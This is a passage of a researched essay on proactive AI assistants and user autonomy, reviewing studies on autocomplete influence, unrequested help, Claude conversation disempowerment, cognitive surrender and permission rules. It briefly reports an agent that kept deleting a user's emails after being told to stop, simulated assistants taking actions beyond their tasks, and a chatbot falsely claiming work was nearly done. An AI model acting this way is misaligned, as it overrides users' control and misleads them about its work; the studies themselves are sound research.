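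The writers still felt in control, because they could refuse or change anything. One saw in the replay that the essay had drifted from a neutral position, and was "fine with it". Under Christman's revised account of autonomy, what matters is whether knowing the history of a view would alienate someone from it, so that answer is a reason to call the view the writer's own. A few participants did notice the slant. One decided not to use the suggestions because they were so positive, but still accepted a few to see how the tool worked. Another typed fast to stop them from appearing.

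Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. They used a language model to sort the text and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as mental health. People who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. So people may express an assistant's ideas in their own words, which would help explain why those who never pressed the tab key also changed their opinions.

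However, these figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between writers randomly assigned an assistant in favour of social media and those assigned one against it gives firmer evidence, because the writers' own interests did not affect which one they got.

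Something similar could happen when Ana replies to her friend. She opens the message and pauses, not yet sure about Thursday, and "I'd love to come!" appears in grey. She checks whether that's true, and it is. But she would also love to sing, and she might have thought of that if she'd had a little longer to think.

### When an offer feels like an insult

People can also react badly to help that hardly influences them. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) studied "self-threat", which people feel when something challenges their sense of being good or successful. Unrequested help can cause self-threat by implying that they aren't competent.

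In one study, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions they asked ChatGPT for ideas, and in others it offered ideas without being asked. Further versions replaced ChatGPT with a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and said how willing they would be to accept the help.

The second study asked 571 workers to imagine an assistant built into PowerPoint. The assistant either answered a request, offered help and waited for a reply, or announced that it had "taken the liberty" of drafting the presentation. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean more threat or more willingness.

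| Imagined help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, not asked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, not asked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant, asked | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant, offers and waits | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant, has already made a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, most of all when it came from a colleague, so people's dislike of it isn't specific to machines. But people found the AI's help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague, unlike asking software, feels like part of an ordinary exchange of favours.

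The effects were modest for AI. The averages imply that a typical person whom ChatGPT approached unasked felt more threatened than roughly 60% of those who had asked it for help. For the PowerPoint assistant that offered help and waited, the figure was about 64%. Participants who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help, and Harari and Amir conclude that the threat made them reluctant. But participants answered the questions about threat and willingness in the same survey, so a general dislike of the assistant could have affected both.

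People found the PowerPoint assistant about as threatening when it asked "Would you like me to proceed?" as when it had already gone ahead, and the small difference could easily be chance. This doesn't show that permission makes no difference, because the assistant that asked still needed the person to upload the data, while the other had finished a draft. Someone who minded the loss of control might also have been pleased about the saved work.

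These situations are also imagined, so they can show how people react to the idea of unrequested help, but not whether that reaction would last after a month with a tool that was often useful. Colleagues judge each other on presentations, so help with one may feel more threatening than help with a chore. Ana probably wouldn't feel incompetent if software found her a restaurant. She might be more bothered if it drafted her an apology to the choir, since that could imply she doesn't know how to apologise.

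A smaller study, also of imagined situations, had similar results. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI, varying how competent it was and how much initiative it took. Participants generally reported feeling more ownership of the work and finding it more meaningful when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. People may therefore prefer a worse assistant if a better one leaves them with less to be proud of.

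### Suggestions that are easy to ignore

People who use an actual tool for several days can be much more relaxed about interruptions. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people wrote with AI "partners" for a week. Each person could design their own, such as one that prompted the writer for evidence whenever an argument lacked it. When the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected some text, the software checked whether feedback from any partner would be relevant. If so, a small tag with the partner's name and an emoji appeared beside the text.

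Writers who clicked on the tag saw a suggestion phrased as a question, and could then ask the partner to change the text. The tag faded after 15 seconds, so they didn't have to dismiss it. Participants often ignored the tags to keep writing. Their satisfaction averaged 8.2 out of 10 across 66 writing sessions and rose over the week.

The participants worked for one large software company and already used AI for writing daily or weekly, so they were probably easier to please than most people. They had also chosen what help to receive and roughly when, so the suggestions were less of a surprise than ChatGPT's message in the imagined office. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and don't claim to have shown that the tool works. The study shows that some people can be comfortable with frequent unrequested suggestions, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show which feature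 made them comfortable.

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to short-story writing. The system monitored writers for signs that they were stuck, such as pauses and deletions, prepared suggestions in the background, and quietly notified them when the suggestions were ready. In a trial with 11 people, it seemed to help them explore ideas and express themselves, though it also caused some friction over timing and control. In another trial, with ten people, writers engaged much more with the suggestions when the system used their behaviour as well as their text to choose them. Greater engagement could mean that the suggestions were more useful or only that they were harder to pass up, and the trial was too small to support firm conclusions.

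Someone can ignore a tag that shows only a name and an emoji without ever reading the suggestion, so it can't give her an idea, whereas she has usually read at least part of an autocomplete suggestion before ignoring it, because the words appear where she is looking. She can refuse to use a phrase and still be thinking about it, like the people who never pressed the tab key. This difference may matter more than how annoying either one is. For Ana, a notice saying "I have an idea about Thursday" would be easier to ignore in this sense than a finished acceptance, even though she can decline both with one tap.

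People who open the tags may still be influenced by them. The autocomplete experiments randomly varied the views behind the suggestions and then measured the writers' opinions, but neither writing study did this. A question such as "What would a critic say?" also directs the writer's attention. It probably determines less of the content than a completed sentence does, because the writer has to find the answer, but a writer who gets the same question every day may start to see every essay as an argument to defend.

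### What people say they want

When researchers ask people how much an assistant should do, the answers depend heavily on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI to do, from "none" to "the entire amount", if it could do the whole task.

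People were most willing to hand over communication and travel to an AI, and less willing to hand over work and matters of physical or mental health. They wanted the AI to do more when they trusted it, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money. They wanted it to do less when they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas, but they didn't predict people's answers once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

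Communication's high result is striking because, in experiments on writing, AI has influenced people without their noticing. People who hand over their messages may think they are giving up only the typing. The survey can't show whether participants thought this, and "communication" covers tasks as different as confirming an appointment and consoling a friend. The 45 tasks averaged fewer than 60 answers each, so comparisons between areas are more reliable than comparisons between single tasks.

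The survey also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should help. A researcher sorted the answers, and an answer could fall into several groups:

- 66.2% asked for help, advice or joint work on the task.
- 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result.
- 13.4% asked for continuing help, such as monitoring or reminders.
- 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, choose or make the final decision.

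The last figure looks low compared with the surveys and launches that stress user control, but the other 91% wouldn't necessarily let an AI have the final say. People often don't mention what they take for granted. Someone who asks for a travel plan, for example, may assume that nothing will be booked until she agrees. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved. That fits the large share who asked for joint work, but the open answers give less support to the claim about final authority.

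The survey asked about delegation, so it can't show directly how people feel about help they didn't request. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) offers more direct evidence. Mihale-Wilson asked 305 people about assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, the milder kind of steering, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they didn't always think such actions reduced their autonomy.

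People may object to an assistant acting alone for reasons other than autonomy. It might make a mistake, waste money or seem creepy. A user might not want an assistant to book dinner because it once chose the wrong restaurant, not because they think the decision is theirs to make. A company that asks only whether people want assistants to act alone therefore won't learn whether its users feel they are losing control of their lives. Similarly, people who accept gentle steering may do so because it doesn't feel like steering.

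People can also be wrong about what they want from a tool. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices between pairs of imagined situations, picking the one in which they would rather have help with a draft. They said urgency mattered most to them, but the effort of writing predicted their choices and urgency did not. An assistant that followed their stated wishes would offer help with urgent one-line replies but not with a long letter that could wait.

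These choices were hypothetical too, and people can state a wish to set a limit as well as to describe a preference. So we can't yet conclude that assistants should ignore what people say and follow what they choose.

### Feeling in charge and being in charge

A worker who gets a pop-up offer of help can turn it down and carry on as before, but on average they feel worse than if they had asked for help. A writer using biased autocomplete can also refuse every phrase, yet drifts towards the tool's opinion and calls it balanced. Felt autonomy, a person's sense of being in charge, may therefore not reflect how much the help has affected their choice.

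It is plausible that people mistake harmless help for a threat to their autonomy, but so far the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they overlook influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions and awareness in the same experiments, so they can show that many people miss an influence. Harari and Amir measured self-threat, which is mainly a worry about competence. It overlaps with feeling controlled, but a person might feel insulted by an offer and still be quite sure that the decision is hers. None of these researchers gave the same people both a resented offer and an unnoticed influence and asked how free they felt each time.

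People might overlook this loss of control because they seem to judge whether they are in control by checking whether they can still say no. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews did this, and they were right that they could still reject suggestions. But a committee member who can vote down any motion and never propose one has less control than she might think. Similarly, an assistant that supplies the next sentence lets the writer reject it but determines much of what she considers. She can notice an interruption that implies she needs help far more easily than she can notice that a suggestion kept her from having an idea of her own.

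As a group, the participants were wrong about whether the AI had influenced them, whatever one thinks about autonomy. Some of those who said it hadn't may have been right, because the average shift doesn't show which individuals changed their opinions. On several accounts of autonomy, the new opinions could also be fully the participants' own, since they read the suggestions, agreed with some and wrote what they believed. But a questionnaire that asked whether they had felt free to form their own opinions would not have detected the influence at all.

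Felt autonomy is still worth measuring, but it would be a bad target to optimize for. Suppose users dislike the message "Would you like help replying?" because it makes them feel clumsy, so the makers of Ana's assistant replace it with a suggested reply in grey text that appears when the user opens a conversation. Complaints fall, and users report feeling more in control. Ana used to close the pop-up with some irritation and then think about whether to go on Thursday. Now she sees "I'd love to come!" before she has thought about it.

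## What do people hand over in practice, and do they lose the ability to decide?

In the writing experiments, researchers chose the tool, the topic and often the bias. *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026, is the first large study of what people hand over in ordinary chatbot conversations, when nobody has set them a task. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

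The team defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it gives someone false beliefs, leads her to value judgements that aren't her own, or leads her to act against her values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the team mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation has one of these results. They compare it to seeing a doctor. Patients depend on doctors for prescriptions and for their understanding of their own health, so every doctor has the potential to disempower them, though a good doctor doesn't.

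### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The team looked for three kinds of potential:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude could give the user a false picture of the world. Ana might ask whether two curt messages mean the choir director dislikes her, and Claude might tell her they clearly do.
- **Value judgement distortion:** The user leaves it to Claude to decide what is right or important. Ana might ask whether missing rehearsal makes her a bad person.
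- **Action distortion:** The user hands over decisions or actions that should express her values. Ana might ask what to tell the choir and send Claude's answer word for word.

A small Anthropic model first discarded conversations that were almost irrelevant to the question, such as coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. The researchers learned what the conversations were like by reading machine-written summaries of groups of similar ones. These approximate rates come from Anthropic's own account of the study.

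| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What a severe case involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgements |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions and actions, in different areas of life, to Claude |

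Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The severe rates also leave out most of the delegation. Action distortion potential is the rarest of the three kinds at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. In a moderate case, the user regularly leaves significant but isolated decisions to Claude. If Ana often asked a chatbot to settle clashes in her diary and write her apologies, she would probably be a moderate case.

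Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not to count severe cases precisely. The table implies about 13,000 conversations with moderate action distortion potential and 250 with severe. If the model had wrongly rated 1% of the moderate conversations as severe, those roughly 130 errors would make up about half of the severe total.

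The risk was highest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. So the overall rates are low partly because many people use Claude to write code. An assistant that mostly handled its user's messages and free time might have a much higher rate.

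Users most often left actions to Claude in personal relationships. In one group of conversations, they kept returning for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. This fits the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which communication was among the things people were most willing to hand over. Users seldom objected to what Claude wrote, though they objected more often to its scripts and plans than to its moral verdicts.

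### Who was most at risk

Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it for daily life in about 1 in 2,500. In about 1 in 3,900, the user treated Claude as an absolute authority, sometimes calling it "Master". In general, the more severe any of these factors was, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential.

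This doesn't show that the factors cause disempowerment. Someone in a crisis may ask for more help and also be more likely to get bad help. The signs of dependence are ambiguous too. One user wrote that "my brain cannot hold structure alone", and others asked whether to shower or eat first. An assistant that answers such questions might be taking over a person's everyday decisions, or it might be helping someone with a planning disorder get through the morning. A single transcript can't show whether the user would otherwise have decided alone or done nothing.

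### Regret and approval

In some conversations, users reported that they had sent Claude-written messages to partners, former partners or relatives and regretted it. They wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, and had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100. They found no cases in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted.

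These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Those who acted on false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so they had no regret to report. But regret doesn't always mean that someone was disempowered. A man who sends an angry message and gets blocked may blame Claude for a decision that was entirely his own.

Users tended to like these conversations at the time. The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs.

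People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, approving of a conversation at the time is weak evidence that it helped. The paper cites two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found clear long-term gains in well-being.

Ratings matter because companies use them in training. A preference model learns from people's judgements to score possible replies, and the company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. To test what such a model encourages, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. An Anthropic preference model then picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely changed as the sets grew, whereas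 it would have fallen if the model had penalised them. So training with this model would neither strongly encourage such replies nor get rid of them.

The model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which may have hidden a real effect. It sometimes rated the same advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best". Those words might not have made much difference to a user who was about to send the message anyway.

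Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, even within the same subjects. The team couldn't tell why. Users may have started to trust Claude with more personal problems, or people with such problems may have become more likely to leave ratings.

The study covers one company's users, and that company's staff led it and used its own models as judges. More importantly for anticipatory assistance, the users had nearly always asked for what they got. Anthropic writes that disempowerment came from "people voluntarily ceding" their agency. That describes the transcripts fairly, but a user who asks for one message after another may never have decided to let Claude run her relationship. If an assistant drafted the messages before she asked, researchers would have even less evidence, because the transcript would have no "what should I say?" in it.

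### What daily users think they gain

People who use chatbots every day often describe feeling empowered. Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025 (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). Participants recorded short videos about using AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices.

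Participants most often reported that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape the world around them. Charmaine, in Singapore, thought it had improved her emails and preparation for meetings, and that this had earned her more respect and better pay. Koh, whose son is autistic, had learned enough to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees.

People often cared more about how a chatbot had helped them than about its mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including recognising the signs of spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

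Beacock and colleagues warn that some of these gains may be illusory and that others may weaken abilities people will need later. Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the research. The study recruited people who still used AI every day, so it missed anyone who had felt less capable because of it and stopped.

Its results can still fit with the Claude study, because the two measured different things. The philosopher Carina Prunkl distinguishes autonomy as authenticity, which means pursuing goals that are truly one's own, from autonomy as agency, which means being able to pursue them effectively. A person can gain agency while losing authenticity, as Ana might if a chatbot helped her become much better at arranging dinners she doesn't especially want.

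The same conversation could also count as a gain in one study and a risk in the other. Angela, an American with several jobs and little support, called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If Claude had told her that her partner was toxic and she must leave, Opus 4.5 might well have flagged the conversation for value judgement distortion. Whether the conversation helped or harmed her depends on what her partner was like and what she wanted, which the researchers could not check in either study.

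Angela wasn't unusual in this respect. People with unpredictable lives and few supports reported the largest gains. Sharma's team found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with similarly vulnerable users, so it may be hard to protect such people by restricting help without taking away what they value most about it.

Some participants worried about losing abilities. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Lila kept asking ChatGPT to revise her emails because she assumed its versions were better than hers, then blamed herself for the wasted time. She said she had doubted herself all her life, so AI may have given her a new way to act on that doubt rather than caused it.

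### Accepting wrong answers

These worries are about lasting change, but people may also stop thinking for themselves as soon as an answer is available. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a specific task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when an engineer uses a calculator.

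They tested it in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first experiment and in a later one that added money and feedback.

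| Condition | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, the AI raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 or 15 when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People with access to the AI were also more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for those without access.

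Not everyone who followed a wrong answer from the AI had surrendered. More than half of the answers that people gave without AI were also wrong, and the AI had been told to make the mistake that the questions invite, so many people who accepted its answer would probably have made the same mistake themselves. Shaw and Nave also judge surrender by the result, so they count someone who examined the explanation and was fooled the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the share of people who followed the AI.

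Trusting the chatbot wasn't foolish either, since people had no reason to expect sabotage. Given the gains and losses in the first experiment, having the AI would have improved average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), in which Shaw and Nave discuss their findings, says deferring can be rational when AI is more accurate than people. That defence works for puzzles with one right answer, but it is harder to apply to Ana's Thursday because the answer depends partly on what she cares about.

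When the AI was wrong, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or who enjoy demanding thinking lost less accuracy, while people who trusted AI more lost more. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave set a 30-second limit on each question. The limit lowered accuracy, but people were still more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

In the later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. But the incentives and feedback also made people much better at answering without AI. When the AI was wrong, they scored about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 for the others. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question unaided, but it suggests that bad advice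 still makes motivated people considerably less accurate.

Participants chose whether to open the chat and did so for only slightly more than half of the questions. In the two later experiments, participants who used it at most once did about as well as people without AI, whether the AI was set to be right or wrong. An assistant that displayed its answer unasked would remove this protection. Shaw and Nave didn't test such an assistant, but the autocomplete experiments, in which people's opinions shifted even if they never accepted a suggestion, give some reason to expect a stronger effect.

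### When the AI help stops

To find out whether people have lost the ability to decide, researchers have to take the AI away and see how well people decide without it, because someone who defers to an AI for an afternoon may still have that ability.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it for some examinations and not for others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

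These were experienced doctors, and a fall of six points could mean missed cancers. The AI also marks spots without being asked about each one, so in this respect it is closer than a chatbot to an assistant that takes the initiative.

However, the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't establish the cause. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Shaw and Nave nonetheless cite the study as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can erode doctors' unaided performance.

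Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, because they had got used to a system that would alert them. Three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after thousands of examinations. The difference hardly matters to a patient whose doctor missed something, but lapsed attention might return within days if the AI were gone for good, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

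A randomised trial in a Turkish high school gives better evidence about cause, though it concerned learning a skill rather than losing one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with no AI, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group on the practice problems, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. Those with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about as well as the no-AI group in the exam.

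So the harm depended on how the chatbot helped. Many students who could get the answer from the chatbot seem to have used it as a crutch, whereas hints left students with work to do. Those who used the ordinary chatbot also didn't realise they had learned less. An adult who has managed her own evenings for twenty years is in a different position from a teenager learning algebra, but she might be just as slow to notice that she was getting less practice.

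None of these studies tested whether people become worse at deciding how to live. Wharton Executive Education warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may lose the ability to reason independently, and that nobody will notice until it is needed. Shaw and Nave's experiments each involved a single session, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Which skills does autonomy need?

Even a proven loss of skill might not reduce anyone's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want because they have satellite navigation. On this view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see her situation accurately, sense what matters to her, or act on her values.

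The example assumes that satellite navigation keeps working. A driver who can't read a map has fewer options if her phone dies, so losing a practical skill can matter when the replacement is unreliable or someone else can withdraw it. But people already depend on plumbers and power stations without thinking they have stopped governing their own lives. If Ana forgot how to book a table, she could ask a friend or learn again in five minutes.

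It would be more serious if she stopped noticing that dinner clashed with choir, because she can't weigh a conflict she hasn't seen. The colonoscopy study is most relevant here, since finding adenomas depends on noticing them. She also needs to recognize when the assistant's advice is bad. Someone who can't may be able to overrule her assistant or switch it off, but not know when she should. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that many people already find it hard to recognize bad advice on simple puzzles.

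Acting on one's values can also take skill. Declining an invitation without hurting a friend depends partly on finding the right words, and people get better at it by trying and getting it wrong a few times. In a 2015 article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of such abilities "moral deskilling". She argues that people learn when and how to be honest, patient or kind through repeated practice in real situations, and that machines could take away chances to practise. A robot that looked after an elderly father would spare his daughter much tiring work, but she might have fewer chances to learn how to care for someone.

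Vallor didn't think this was inevitable. She thought technology could also give people more practice, or free them to concentrate on the situations that teach them most. Charmaine's colleagues told her she had spoken differently since she started using AI, which suggests she learned from the drafts as well as sending them. The romantic messages in the Claude study are less hopeful, since users kept coming back for the next line and didn't seem to learn to write their own.

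By Vallor's argument, writing the apology to the choir is better practice for Ana than booking the restaurant, even though both are chores. If she writes it herself, she has to imagine how the other singers will feel, and may decide to go to rehearsal after all. If the assistant writes it, she may still imagine their feelings when she reads the draft carefully, but she gets no practice if she approves it without thinking.

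Deciding for oneself takes confidence as well as skill. Someone like Lila might write good emails but still hand them over because she doesn't trust her judgement. On Mackenzie's account, she would lack some self-authorisation, the sense of being entitled to decide. Testing her writing without AI wouldn't reveal this, because she would have to rely on herself.

People also differ in what they have to lose. The choir member who loses track of time was never good at planning, so a daily reminder takes little away from him. Ana is good at planning, and would be giving up that skill if she relied on one.

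If Ana's judgement did weaken, she might see few signs of it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people rejected more of the AI's mistakes when they had a reason to be accurate and learned straight away whether each answer was right. Nobody can give Ana that feedback about her Thursdays. If she approves a dinner on a night when she would have found singing more meaningful, she will probably enjoy the meal and never realise she had missed something more important to her.

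## How can an assistant take initiative and leave the choice with the user?

Ana may not notice when her judgement slips, so her assistant has to be designed to help keep her choices her own. Some methods limit what the assistant may do unasked, and others are meant to ensure that she really makes the decision when it asks her.

### Matching initiative to the choice

Muse, dots and Tasks ask for approval mainly when a mistake could do harm. A fuller rule would also consider whether Ana can undo the action and how much it matters to her to make the decision herself. An action can call for approval on one of these grounds but not on another, as five invented cases show.

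| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can Ana undo it? | Does she care about deciding? | Suitable initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a newsletter | Very little | Easily | No | Acts and reports |
| Holding a table that is free to cancel | Little | Easily | Hardly | Acts and reports, but writes to nobody else |
| Buying a non-refundable train ticket for a trip she has planned | Some money | No | Hardly | Prepares and asks |
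| Answering her friend about Thursday | Some embarrassment | Not fully | Yes | Informs, and drafts only once she has decided |
| Leaving the choir | Serious | Perhaps not | Very much | Waits |

Kaur and colleagues borrow a similar idea, the "inverted doughnut", from research on employees who take initiative. The center contains prescribed duties, where improvising endangers other people. The ring around it contains actions where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected, and anything beyond the ring is overreach. Holding a table is within the ring, and accepting the dinner is overreach. But Kaur and colleagues point out that the doughnut only limits how far someone goes and doesn't ensure that they understand the situation, so it wouldn't help an assistant that has no information about Ana's solo.

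The column about caring is the hardest to fill in. A designer can begin with what most people care about and let Ana correct it, but her willingness to give up a choice may not show how much she cares about it. IT:U's *Human autonomy and AI*, a news item from an Austrian university, describes Dinara Talypova's research on assistants that manage interruptions. She found that people accept having fewer choices when a system shares their values, and that their sense of agency mattered little by comparison. That may be sensible delegation, but it also means that Ana will resist less as an assistant that seems to share her values takes over more.

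An assistant can also wait or stay silent instead of acting or asking. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours. Ferreira thinks it should raise the warning, save the health alert for a pause and summarise the messages later, unless one of them says that a child is hurt. Ferreira, who works for an AI company, also wants the assistant to record when it deliberately holds back, so that the user can see what it noticed and chose not to mention. His paper is theoretical and reports no tests.

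### Standing permissions

Ferreira would have the assistant act under a mandate, a continuing authority that the user can revoke. A mandate could consist of standing permissions, rules that Ana sets in advance for different kinds of action. She might let the assistant reserve tables that can be cancelled for free, forbid it to write to the choir, and tell it to ask her about anything that clashes with a rehearsal. She would decide the rules without having to approve every booking.

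A rule written into the conversation isn't enough to leave the choice with the user, because the model can misread or ignore it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Separate software between the assistant and the email service can block such deletions.

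Yan also tested whether people's own rules protect them. 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group allowed or refused each action. For another group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

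| Outcome | Decided on each action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the seven extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules therefore blocked the fewest extra actions. After statistical correction, this difference remained significant compared with the people who decided on each action, but not compared with the screened group. Setting rules did not reliably reduce total time either.

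The rules did so little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set. In this group, 148 extra actions went ahead, 133 of them because the user approved them when asked. This is partly because ten of the 35 people had already forbidden the assistant to read private information, so it didn't ask them about that. But even with those ten included, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35, compared with 12 of the 34 people who decided on each action. People may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, though Yan didn't test this explanation. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

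An extra action isn't always unwanted. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have been glad of it. The experiment is stronger evidence that the rules failed to keep the assistant to its task than that people lost control. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a survey of felt autonomy would not have detected the difference between them.

"Ask" only postpones a decision, so Ana would get more protection from a few firm rules about matters she has already settled. But firm rules can fail, partly because software can misapply them. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories. In a test of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. A rule can also be wrong for a case Ana didn't foresee. For example, the choir director might be locked out of the rehearsal hall when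 the assistant isn't allowed to write to the choir.

Permissions should therefore expire. If Ana lets the assistant accept dinner invitations while her choir is on its summer break, that permission should lapse when rehearsals resume. An expiry date limits the harm from a forgotten rule, but it also means asking Ana another question, which she may answer without thinking. Expiry dates make the most sense for permissions that could do real damage if her circumstances changed, and hardly any sense for permission to file newsletters.

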